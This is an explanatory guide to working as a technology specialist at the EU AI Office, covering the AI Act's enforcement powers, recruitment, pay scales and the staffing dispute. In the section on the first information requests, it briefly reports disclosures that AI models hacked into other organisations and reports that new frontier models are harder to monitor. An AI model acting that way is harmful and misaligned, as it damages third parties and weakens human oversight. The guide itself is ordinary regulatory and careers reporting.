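# Joining the EU AI Office as a technical specialist: how hiring works, what it pays and the dispute over staffing

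## What the AI Office does and what its technical specialists work on

The European AI Office implements and enforces the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in 2024. The office is based in Brussels and is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to investigate and fine the companies behind large AI models. It recruits machine-learning engineers, security researchers and AI safety specialists to help use that power, and the Commission calls them technology specialists. Most join on one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total.

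The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, not a separate body. The AI Act's references to the Office mean the Commission, according to the definition reproduced in *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an explanatory website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The Office's specialists are therefore Commission employees, and the Commission issues any fines.

### What the AI Act asks of model providers

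The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software, which are legal under conditions. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own rules. They can do many different tasks, and a single model may be used in many products.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language. Its provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred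 times as much computation, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Under the legal definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a "systemic risk" is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Providers have to test for these risks themselves, including by adversarial testing, in which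 testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

### The powers since 2 August 2026

These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when it gained a graduated set of powers.

The mildest power is the request for information. *Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider has to keep, and anything else necessary to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

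Evaluating models under Article 92 is the task that depends most on technical staff. The Office may test a model only if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the Office. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

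*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted two weeks before enforcement began, lets evaluators demand access to a model's ordinary programming interface (API), source code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators may also get the means to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. Their access can match that of the provider's own employees, and the regulation does not set that as the limit. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation after checking their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months.

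*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a serious systemic risk found by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written answer and, if the provider asks, give it access to the case file. In urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures based on an initial finding of infringement, including keeping a model off the market.

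The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, left these arrangements largely unchanged. It began as a proposal to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published during the negotiations, noted that such a delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

### The first information requests

The Office used the mildest of its powers within a month. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler thought the request was less simple than its title suggested, and described the supervision before August as very cooperative. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests,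 according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, digitally and physically, from theft by a person or an AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some providers got no such questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had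 not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and after that a fine.

The emphasis on security clearly stemmed from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by McNeil, that their models had hacked into other organisations. Both companies made these disclosures shortly before enforcement began. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission went back to them in November with further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and what lay behind reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

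All of this is paperwork, and lawyers alone cannot judge whether the safeguards it describes would stop a real attacker. The same newsletter reports that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about evaluation results and computing power, and to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission is still asking questions in the enforcement steps that Uuk and Euractiv describe, and its more technical powers have yet to be tested publicly.

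### Units and kinds of staff

According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Office had more than 125 staff, six units and two advisers in May 2026. The two most relevant units here are Regulation and Compliance (A.2), which works with member states so that they apply the Act consistently, and AI Safety (A.3), which evaluates models that pose systemic risk and works with industry and others to identify risks and ways to reduce them. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), a post on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this division of labour, but it dates from the Office's first months, so the details may have changed.

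The other four units mostly promote AI. They cover research and robotics, innovation policy, uses for the public good such as weather modelling, and health and life science. One adviser handles international affairs. The other, the lead scientific adviser, guides the scientific work on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, that post went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

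The European Commission's recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is mainly for A.2 and A.3. The Commission expects to offer about 40 contract-agent jobs during 2027, if the budget allows, for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

"Contract agent" is one of four kinds of staff that a newcomer will meet in the Commission:

- A permanent official holds a post in the institution's budget with no end date, normally after passing an open competition.
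- A temporary agent is usually on a fixed-term contract, and is paid on the same scale as officials.
- A contract agent works outside the budget's list of posts, under separate rules and on a separate pay scale. There are four function groups, and technology specialists enter the highest, FG IV. Their contracts fall under Article 3b of the EU's employment conditions for non-permanent staff, which covers auxiliary tasks.
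- A seconded national expert stays an employee of a national ministry, regulator or similar body, which goes on paying the salary and lends the person to the Commission for a limited time.

### What a technology specialist does

The first task listed in the call is evaluation. Specialists develop tools, methods and benchmarks for measuring a general-purpose model's capabilities, reach and systemic risks, and they run the evaluations. The work also covers AI systems, meaning the products built around a model. The European Commission said one aim of the Digital Omnibus proposal was to give the AI Office centralised oversight of systems built on general-purpose models.

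Specialists also work on investigations, in case teams with lawyers and policy staff. Some investigations run jointly with member states. A case can begin, for example, when a company that builds on someone else's model complains about the model's provider, or when someone who works with a provider reports a violation through a whistleblower tool. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies can submit these complaints. During an investigation, the Commission may interview the provider's staff.

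A third task is to track the technology, the market and emerging risks. In November 2026 the Office presented the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, with a review of model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The rest of the job is dealing with companies, member states, other countries and scientists, and writing the procedures for enforcement. Writing procedures may take more time than an applicant expects, because the Office's powers are only a few months old.

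The Commission describes ten sub-profiles and invites anyone who fits at least one, or who brings a useful mix of skills, to apply. This table groups the sub-profiles only to make them easier to read.

| Area | Sub-profile | Experience the Commission has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | AI safety | Model evaluations, red-teaming, interpretability, alignment, jailbreaks, safety monitoring |
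| | AI security | Protecting model weights, security audits, AI-enabled cyber threats |
| Building AI | AI and machine learning | Language models, agents, large-scale training, computer vision |
| | Software engineering | Complex AI systems, or strong general engineering with a demonstrable interest in AI |
| | Infrastructure | Chips, training and inference infrastructure, the hardware supply chain |
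| Risks and society | Risk areas | Loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber; manipulation |
| | Sociotechnical | Experiments and surveys on AI's risks and benefits to society |
| | Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, scenarios, economics of AI, game theory |
| Audit and delivery | Audit and compliance | Checking models and systems against regulatory requirements |
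| | Technical project management | Bringing complex AI projects to completion across disciplines |

Someone who has never trained a large model could still be suited to the work in several of these rows. Eligibility also depends on formal conditions covering citizenship, languages and an EU test.

### How the job differs from laboratory and institute work

A specialist at the AI Office examines models that other people built and influences them through the law, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company works on the company's own models and can help change them. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also examine other people's models, but they depend on the developers' cooperation. According to the 2024 post on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the main difference between the AI Office and the British and American institutes is that the Office can compel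 a company to correct or recall a model.

The Office needs one of the two legal grounds before it can order an evaluation, whereas an institute can test whatever a developer agrees to share. The Office's results may also be challenged. A provider facing a fine can hire outside technical experts, who may read the Commission's file under confidentiality terms and look for weaknesses in the evidence. An evaluation that is good enough for research may not withstand that scrutiny, so specialists are likely to spend considerable effort on documentation and on making tests repeatable.

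The other drawback is secrecy. The Commission must not disclose the business secrets it obtains in proceedings, so specialists will probably never publish much of the most interesting material. The 2024 post advertised the chance to pioneer "frontier research" on evaluations and risk. The 2026 call still includes developing new evaluation methods, but it does not list publishing among the tasks, and the Commission presents the job as a place on an enforcement team.

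## How a technology specialist is hired, from the call to the contract

The Commission fills most of its technology specialist jobs from a pool of candidates. It opens the pool with a call for expression of interest, and people who respond are not guaranteed a test, an interview or a job. The latest call for the AI Office dates from July 2026 and closed at noon on 8 September, according to the European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026).

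The Commission does not appear to have opened a newer call for technology specialists by early December 2026. People who missed the deadline can still register in the EU's general database of contract-agent candidates, which has no closing date, and watch for separate vacancies, as DG CONNECT advertises some jobs outside the pool. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), for example, is a notice for contract-agent work in unit A.2 with a deadline of 17 August 2026.

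### Who is eligible

A candidate must be a citizen of an EU member state, with full rights as a citizen. The call contains no residence condition, so a Polish engineer living in California is eligible. British citizens are not eligible, even if they live in Brussels, unless they also have EU citizenship. Candidates must also have completed any military service their country requires and supply character references.

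Candidates must meet two sets of language rules. The European Commission requires thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which runs the database and the test, has stricter rules. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026) requires C1 (advanced) in the first language and B2 (upper intermediate) in the second, which must be English, French or German. This is easy for most European engineers, who can give English as their second language. Someone who gives English as their first also needs French or German. An Irish applicant with advanced Irish could avoid that by listing Irish first and English second.

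For function group IV, the graduate level, EPSO requires a diploma for completing at least three years of university studies. Recruiters may accept equivalent professional training if they can justify it in the interest of the service. The technology specialist profile doesn't require a particular degree subject or any minimum experience, so a philosophy graduate who has spent a year red-teaming language models is formally eligible. Lawyers applying under the same call need a law degree and two or three years of relevant practice, depending on the degree.

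That person would not have been eligible in March 2024, when the Commission first recruited technology specialists for the Office. The 2024 conditions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduced them, included a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant field, and at least one year's experience as a researcher, engineer or other technical employee. The Commission has since lowered the formal requirements, but the change may matter less than it seems to, because recruiters still compare candidates' training and experience and can prefer the one with a doctorate.

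### From the form to the offer

Candidates fill in an online form with their education, work history and languages, and supply a CV and a motivation letter. The form covers four profiles, and the Commission asks candidates who fit more than one to choose the area they would most like to work in. Applications for this round closed in September.

**Registration with EPSO.** DG CONNECT selects only people who have separately registered in EPSO's database for contract agents, CAST (Contract Agents Selection Tool). When they apply, candidates must have registered for at least one profile in the right function group, but they do not need to have passed the CAST test.

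None of the 37 CAST profiles is specific to AI. The Commission tells applicants to choose the profile that best suits their education and experience. For most specialists, that will probably be information and communication technology or IT security.

Candidates must also confirm their interest at least every six months, or recruiters can no longer see their details. Someone who registered on the last day of the call must renew by early March 2027, when much of that year's hiring will probably still be to come. Candidates may register for several profiles, but EPSO makes anyone who applies twice for the same profile and function group unavailable to recruiters for a year.

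Whenever a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms in the pool for the "best matches". It has not published a scoring scheme, but it lists some assets, including knowledge of EU policy, experience of regulatory supervision and an understanding of audits. Most applications probably end here, since EPSO warns that only a limited number of registered candidates will be tested, interviewed and offered a job. The call gives no commitment to inform candidates who are not selected and no expiry date for the pool, so a candidate may find it hard to tell a rejection from a delay.

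**The CAST test.** Candidates cannot book the test on their own initiative. They sit it only after a recruiter has shortlisted them. It takes 65 minutes, in the candidate's first language, and consists of multiple-choice reasoning questions with nothing about AI:

| Part | Questions | Time | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 20 | 35 minutes | 10 out of 20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 10 | 20 minutes | 10 out of 20, combined with abstract |
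| Abstract reasoning | 10 | 10 minutes | 10 out of 20, combined with numerical |

A pass is valid for ten years, for every profile in the same or a lower function group. After a fail, recruiters cannot invite the candidate to another test at that level for four months, and someone then has to shortlist them again. EPSO sends invitations through its own website, expects candidates to check their accounts at least every three days, and gives them a limited time to book. A candidate who misses the test has no automatic right to another invitation.

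The recruiting department runs the interview and may add a written, oral or practical test or a simulation. It may also test languages and ask for original documents to check against the application. According to the July 2026 call, the Commission may invite a candidate to a test, an interview or both, and neither invitation commits it to an offer. Candidates must still pass CAST before the Commission can recruit them.

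**Conflicts of interest.** One sentence in the call makes the position subject to conflict-of-interest rules, but the call does not explain them. This could be the most delicate step for someone coming from an AI company. The Commission checks outside evaluators for ties to AI companies. Those checks do not apply to employees, but they give some idea of the Commission's concerns, and an applicant who owns shares in a model provider would be wise to raise the matter early. Some EU contract jobs also require a security clearance.

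**The offer.** A candidate can pass every stage and still not get a job. DG CONNECT expects roughly 40 posts during 2027 across all four profiles, and the Commission has not said how many will go to technology specialists. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

Those who do get an offer start on the extendable one-year contract.

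### Temporary-agent posts and what follows each contract

The AI Office has also advertised posts for temporary agents, but its 2025 calls were a poor fit for most machine-learning engineers. The European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025) advertised a job leading a team working on technical requirements for high-risk AI systems, but it required a master's degree in law and at least five years of legal experience. The European Commission's *Team Leader* (2025), published that December, advertised a job in communication and stakeholder outreach.

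Applicants for the legal post sent a CV and a form straight to the unit and did not take a CAST test. But existing officials and people who had already passed an EU competition had priority, and the Commission could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit. The first contract was for one to three years and could be extended once, by up to two years.

EPSO distinguishes between two types of contract for contract agents, neither of which automatically becomes a permanent job. Technology specialists get an Article 3b contract, which is used at the institutions' headquarters and cannot run beyond six years. An Article 3a contract can lead to an indefinite one, but is available mainly in EU agencies, delegations, the Commission's representations in member states and certain administrative offices.

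| Route | First contract | Longest stay | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, Article 3b (2026 call) | 1 year | 6 years | A competition, an EU agency or an outside job |
| Temporary agent (2025 legal post) | 1 to 3 years | 5 years | A competition or an outside job |
| Permanent official | No end date | Career | Not applicable |

A contract agent can become permanent only by winning a competition. Any eligible EU citizen can enter an open competition. Under the EU's employment conditions for non-permanent staff, the Commission can also admit contract agents to internal competitions after three years of service, but only a small share of appointments can go to them.

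An EU agency may be the more realistic way to stay in EU employment. A CAST pass lasts ten years, so a specialist who leaves the AI Office after six could apply to an agency for an Article 3a contract without retaking the test.

### Is it a fast way in?

Hiring as a contract agent is designed to be faster than becoming an official. In a competition for officials, EPSO tests all the candidates and puts those who pass on a reserve list, and the institutions then interview people from the list. EPSO's *Data science* (2026) sets out this sequence for a competition that closed in June 2026, with diplomas due by 1 October. A contract-agent recruiter can choose a person first and send only that person to the test.

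The other route can be slow and crowded, as the general graduate competition shows. EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) requires a three-year degree but no professional experience. After repeated delays, which EPSO attributed partly to work on old IT systems, about 50,000 people were expected to apply for around 1,400 places on the reserve list, enough for about 3 percent of them (Euronews, 2026). A place on the list does not guarantee a job.

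Experienced specialists have a closer alternative, a competition for permanent officials in AI and cybersecurity. Applications opened on 8 September 2026, the day the AI Office's call closed. According to EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* (2026), candidates could apply until 13 October and have until 14 January 2027 to submit their supporting documents. Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026), a guide for Dutch applicants, describes tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge and writing. Successful candidates will be placed on a list and will still need an institution to pick them from it.

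The contract route looks slow compared with an ordinary job application. The Commission opened its first call for technology specialists on 7 March 2024 and accepted applications until 27 March (era.gv.at, *European AI Office seeks technology specialists*, 2024). It expected to interview applicants between late spring and autumn, so even on the original plan some would have waited half a year. On 12 December, eight and a half months after the deadline, the call was still "undergoing recruitment", according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

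Despite that phrase, some people may already have started work while the Commission kept hiring from the pool. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, reports that two rounds, in March and July 2024, eventually produced 27 technology specialists. It is impossible to work out a typical waiting time without the number of applicants or the dates the 27 started.

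Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that potential hires had taken other jobs while their applications were being processed. Uuk gave no numbers, and the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses. The account is easy to believe because people who can evaluate frontier models have other offers, and candidates in a pool have no date by which to expect an answer.

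Despite slow hiring, the AI Safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller from Google.

The Commission has planned for shorter waits in other rounds. For the legal and policy officers it sought in December 2024, it set a deadline of 15 January 2025 and expected the first people to start that spring. The 2026 call has no comparable timetable. If the Commission spreads the jobs over all of 2027, successful candidates will start between four and sixteen months after the September deadline. The procedure has hardly changed since 2024. The passage on how the Commission picks its "best matches" is nearly identical in the two calls, and in both it refers to DG CONNECT's Platforms directorate instead of the AI Office, presumably because someone copied it from an older call.

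### Citizenship and national balance

Candidates must be EU citizens to be recruited through these calls. The Commission would also like a balance of nationalities across the 27 member states, but the calls set no quota for it.

The Commission is open about the second aim. In the 2025 call for a legal team leader, it strongly encouraged applications from 15 member states with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. It added in the same passage that recruitment remains strictly based on merit and that no posts are reserved for any nationality. The July 2026 call for the pool has no such passage.

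Transformer reported that pressure for balance had nonetheless slowed the Office's hiring and shrunk the pool. András Baneth, a public affairs consultant who follows EU staffing, doubted there was a hard requirement and thought it much more likely that there was "an implicit political desire to have a diverse perspective within the staff". Baneth is an outsider, and the article describes no case in which a candidate lost a job because of nationality. If such a preference does operate, it might help a German engineer and hurt an Italian or French one, since neither Italy nor France was on the 2025 list.

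The citizenship rule has a clearer effect. Siddhi Pal, a policy researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that even if the Office had the capacity to hire more people, the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. Pal said many of the most sought-after Europeans move to the United States for higher pay or settle in hubs such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. Baneth said the Office needs people with a very specialised profile who are willing to live in Brussels.

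Faster paperwork would not make that pool larger. UK AISI, by contrast, says it can work with nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, so it can recruit Americans, Canadians and Indians whom the AI Office has to turn away. At least two AI Office staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found.

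## What the job pays and how that compares with industry

A specialist who is single, has five years' experience and moves to Brussels from another EU country earns about €70,000 a year before deductions and about €55,000 after them. The European Commission's July 2026 call doesn't list a salary. These figures are based on the EU's pay rules, which set contract agents' pay by grade across all EU institutions and agencies. Applicants can therefore work out the offer in advance, but probably can't do much to improve it.

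### Grades, steps and yearly updates

Function group IV has six grades, 13 to 18, with seven steps in each. Newcomers start in grade 13, 14 or 16, depending on how long they have worked. The experience brackets below are from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). The amounts took effect on 1 July 2025 and are from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025).

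| Professional experience | Starting grade | Basic monthly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 |

Only work done after the qualifying degree counts toward the starting grade, according to EU Employment (2026), a private website about EU jobs. The field doesn't seem to matter. When a reader asked about someone with five years in IT and 13 in other work, the site's author replied that all 18 would count. The starting grade therefore reflects years of work but not how scarce a person's skills are, so someone with four years of testing frontier models starts a grade below a general software engineer with six.

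The thresholds are strict, so a recruit one month short of five years starts in grade 13, on €585 a month less, and does not move up on reaching five years. Anyone close to a threshold therefore has reason to check the dates before agreeing when to start.

Staff move up one step every two years. A specialist who starts in grade 14 and stays for the full six years would spend the last two on €5,246, about 4 percent more than at the start. Moving up a grade requires reclassification, the contract agents' version of promotion. EU Employment describes reclassification for contract agents in general, so a candidate with an Article 3b offer may want to ask whether it applies to them.

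The whole pay table also rises once a year. *2025 Annual update*, from the EU staff union Union Syndicale, splits the last increase into 2.5 percent for the cost of living in Belgium and Luxembourg and 0.5 percent for the change in national civil servants' purchasing power, which the EU measures in a sample of ten member states. The formula does not include pay at technology companies, so the yearly update will not close a gap with them.

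The next salary update is due at the end of 2026 and will be backdated to 1 July. Last year's table appeared on 11 December. Union Syndicale (2026) expects an increase of more than 3 percent, so people who join in 2027 will probably earn a little more than the amounts given here.

### From gross to net

The most valuable addition for a newcomer is the expatriation allowance, which is 16 percent of the combined total of basic salary and any household and child allowances. EU Employment says it goes to staff who are not Belgian and have not lived or had their main job in Belgium during the previous five years.

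This is the monthly calculation for a single person in grade 14, step 1:

| | Moves to Brussels from another EU country | Belgian already living in Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic salary | €5,034 | €5,034 |
| Expatriation allowance | €805 | none |
| **Gross pay** | **€5,840** | **€5,034** |
| Pension contribution (14.1% of basic salary) | −€710 | −€710 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance | −€111 | −€111 |
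| EU tax (estimate) | −€385 | −€288 |
| Solidarity levy (estimate) | −€28 | −€14 |
| **Net pay** | **about €4,610** | **about €3,910** |

The insurance, tax and levy figures come from the site EU Employment, and only the employing institution can calculate them exactly. The site used the previous pension contribution rate of 13.1 percent. Union Syndicale reported an increase to 14.1 percent from 1 July 2026, which costs this specialist about €50 a month. A one-point increase in 2025 had already reduced an average pay rise of 3.0 percent to 2.3 percent.

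The newcomer earns about €70,100 gross a year and keeps €55,300. The Belgian colleague earns €60,400 for the same work and keeps €46,900. A non-Belgian who has lived in Brussels too long to qualify as an expatriate may instead get a foreign residence allowance of 4 percent, about €200 a month. These rules favour people who move to Brussels for the job over those who already live there, which suits an office that struggles to attract specialists to the city.

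EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. On these estimates, this tax is about 7 percent of the newcomer's gross pay, and all deductions together come to 21 percent. In an ordinary job where tax and social contributions took 40 to 45 percent, the same person would need a gross salary of roughly €92,000 to €100,000 to take home as much. Comparing gross salaries therefore understates the value of the Commission's offer to someone who would otherwise work for a company in a high-tax country.

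Staff with families are paid more. A married newcomer in the same grade with two children receives a household allowance of €342 and child allowances of €1,054 a month. The expatriation allowance also rises to €1,029, because it is calculated on those amounts too. Gross pay comes to €7,459 a month, of which the family takes home about €6,450. The children can also attend a European School for free, or the family receives an education allowance if there is none nearby.

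### What temporary agents and officials earn

Temporary agents and permanent officials in graduate jobs are paid on the administrator (AD) scale, which starts higher. The last column below includes the 16 percent expatriation allowance for a single newcomer.

| Grade, at step 1 | Basic monthly salary | Gross annual pay with expatriation allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, grade 13 | €4,449 | €61,900 |
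| Contract agent, grade 14 | €5,034 | €70,100 |
| Contract agent, grade 16 | €6,445 | €89,700 |
| AD 5 | €6,153 | €85,600 |
| AD 7 | €7,876 | €109,600 |
| AD 8 | €8,911 | €124,000 |

Even AD 5, the lowest administrator grade in the table, pays 22 percent more than grade 14. EU Employment argues that contract agents in function group IV often do much the same work as temporary agents in AD 5 and AD 6. It attributes this to the years after the 2008–9 financial crisis, when the Commission shifted work to cheaper contracts because member states pressed it to save money. This is one person's reading of EU staffing in general and does not address the AI Office.

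In September 2026, EPSO opened a competition for AI and cybersecurity experts at grade AD 8. Basic pay at AD 8 is 77 percent higher than at grade 14 and 38 percent higher than at grade 16, the highest grade at which a contract agent can start. The EU can therefore pay an experienced AI specialist considerably more than the AI Office's call offers if it hires that person as an official, but this takes longer.

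### How far the salaries fall short

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recent AI Office postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, or about €46,500 to €101,500 at the exchange rate the article uses elsewhere. The range probably covers several kinds of contract, because it starts below the lowest basic salary in function group IV and ends above the highest starting pay for a single contract agent. The specialist in the worked example would earn about $71,000 without the expatriation allowance and $83,000 with it.

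Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who played a key role in the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in any member state and in almost any other sector. But he said they "don't compete" with what people with AI expertise can earn.

The first half of that claim holds for most of the EU, but not for "any member state". A basic salary of €60,400 is 46 percent above the EU's average full-time salary, which was €41,500 in 2025 according to The Brussels Times' *EU wages rise 4.3%, but sharp pay gaps persist across borders* (2026). However, the average was €85,600 in Luxembourg, €73,500 in Denmark and €64,400 in McNamara's own Ireland. These are gross figures for workers of all ages and occupations, and the low EU tax would narrow or reverse some of the differences, but a Danish engineer would not find the basic salary generous.

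The gap with industry depends heavily on which AI job one compares. Transformer notes that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1 million package is 12 times a new specialist's gross pay at the AI Office. The EU tax advantage makes little difference at that level, because someone who paid half of the $1 million in tax would still keep more than seven times the specialist's take-home pay.

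Those packages come from a handful of companies, though, and Transformer gives no median offer. They are a fair comparison for someone with an offer from OpenAI or Anthropic. Many others the Office wants, such as auditors, social scientists and forecasters, are more likely to be choosing between it and a university, a think tank or a consultancy, and Transformer calls the Office's pay decent by academic standards. For a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary European company, who is somewhere in between, the after-tax comparison could be fairly close.

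The Office needs people who can earn high salaries in industry. Harry Law, a University of Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, argued in the same article that setting compute thresholds or deciding what a company must make auditable takes people who understand in detail how developers train and deploy models. Many of those people learned this at the companies that pay the most.

András Baneth, a public affairs consultant, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave the EU little flexibility to attract people from the private sector. The grading rules support his point, since a recruiter can't offer a candidate with four years' experience a higher starting grade, however much they want to hire them. The AD 8 competition shows that the rigidity depends partly on which contract the Commission chooses, but even AD 8 pay would be far below a seven-figure package.

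### The comparison with UK AISI

UK AISI, which is also publicly funded, competes for the same specialists and has had more freedom to hire them. According to Transformer, it has been able to pay more than typical civil service jobs do, but the article gives no figure. British staff pay national income tax, so an AISI salary would have to be well above the Commission's before tax to match it after tax. It is unclear how large the difference in take-home pay is, or whether it always favours London.

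AISI also has advantages besides pay. Its founders kept it free of much of the government's usual bureaucracy so that it could work like one of the "great startups within government", as its chair, Ian Hogarth, put it. It can hire people of more nationalities than the AI Office can, and it began with more than twice as much funding.

In August 2025 AISI said it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. Transformer put the whole AI Office at more than 125 that autumn. Nearly a year later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit. The figures of 90 and 36 aren't exactly comparable, since some of the Office's technical staff may work in other units, but the difference is large. Risto Uuk found it hard to understand why the Office was so much less ambitious than AISI, which has no law to enforce.

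AISI's recruits include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, which shows that a government employer can attract senior people from the leading laboratories. Pay may have been only part of why they joined, as AISI could also offer research on advanced models and fewer procedures.

### Attracting specialists and keeping them

The AI Office has also attracted some well-qualified people, including early recruits from Oxford and Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who left UK AISI for its AI Safety unit. Salary is not decisive for some candidates, and the Office can offer them a part in enforcing a law, which AISI cannot. But these three hires give little indication of how many others saw the pay and didn't apply.

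The two known moves from the AI Office to AISI are hard to interpret because Transformer doesn't report what jobs those people held or why they left. Two departures from a staff of more than 125 would be low turnover for almost any employer, but the loss would be serious if both people were among the few who can run model evaluations.

The AI Office may find it harder to keep specialists over time, because their market value can rise quickly after a few years of examining frontier models, while steps on the pay scale add about 2 percent every two years. Those who joined in 2024 will also start reaching the six-year limit in 2030. The EU's pay rules provide former contract agents with an unemployment allowance of €1,419 to €2,837 a month, which helps after the contract ends but is no reason to stay until then.

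## The dispute over staff numbers and the empty senior posts

Most public criticism of the AI Office concerns its small staff and how long its senior posts stayed empty. The critics were right that hiring was slow. In December 2024, half a year after the Commission announced a plan for more than 140 staff, the Office had about 85. It had more than 140 by June 2026, but only about half of them work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, so the total is a poor measure of how well the Office can supervise AI companies.

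### Headcount against the plans

DG CONNECT first estimated that the Office would need 100 full-time staff. It gave member states that figure in January 2024, in slides circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024). The plan was to attract 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 from within the Commission, according to *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024), a Euronews report based on meeting minutes. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked where the money would come from and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough people.

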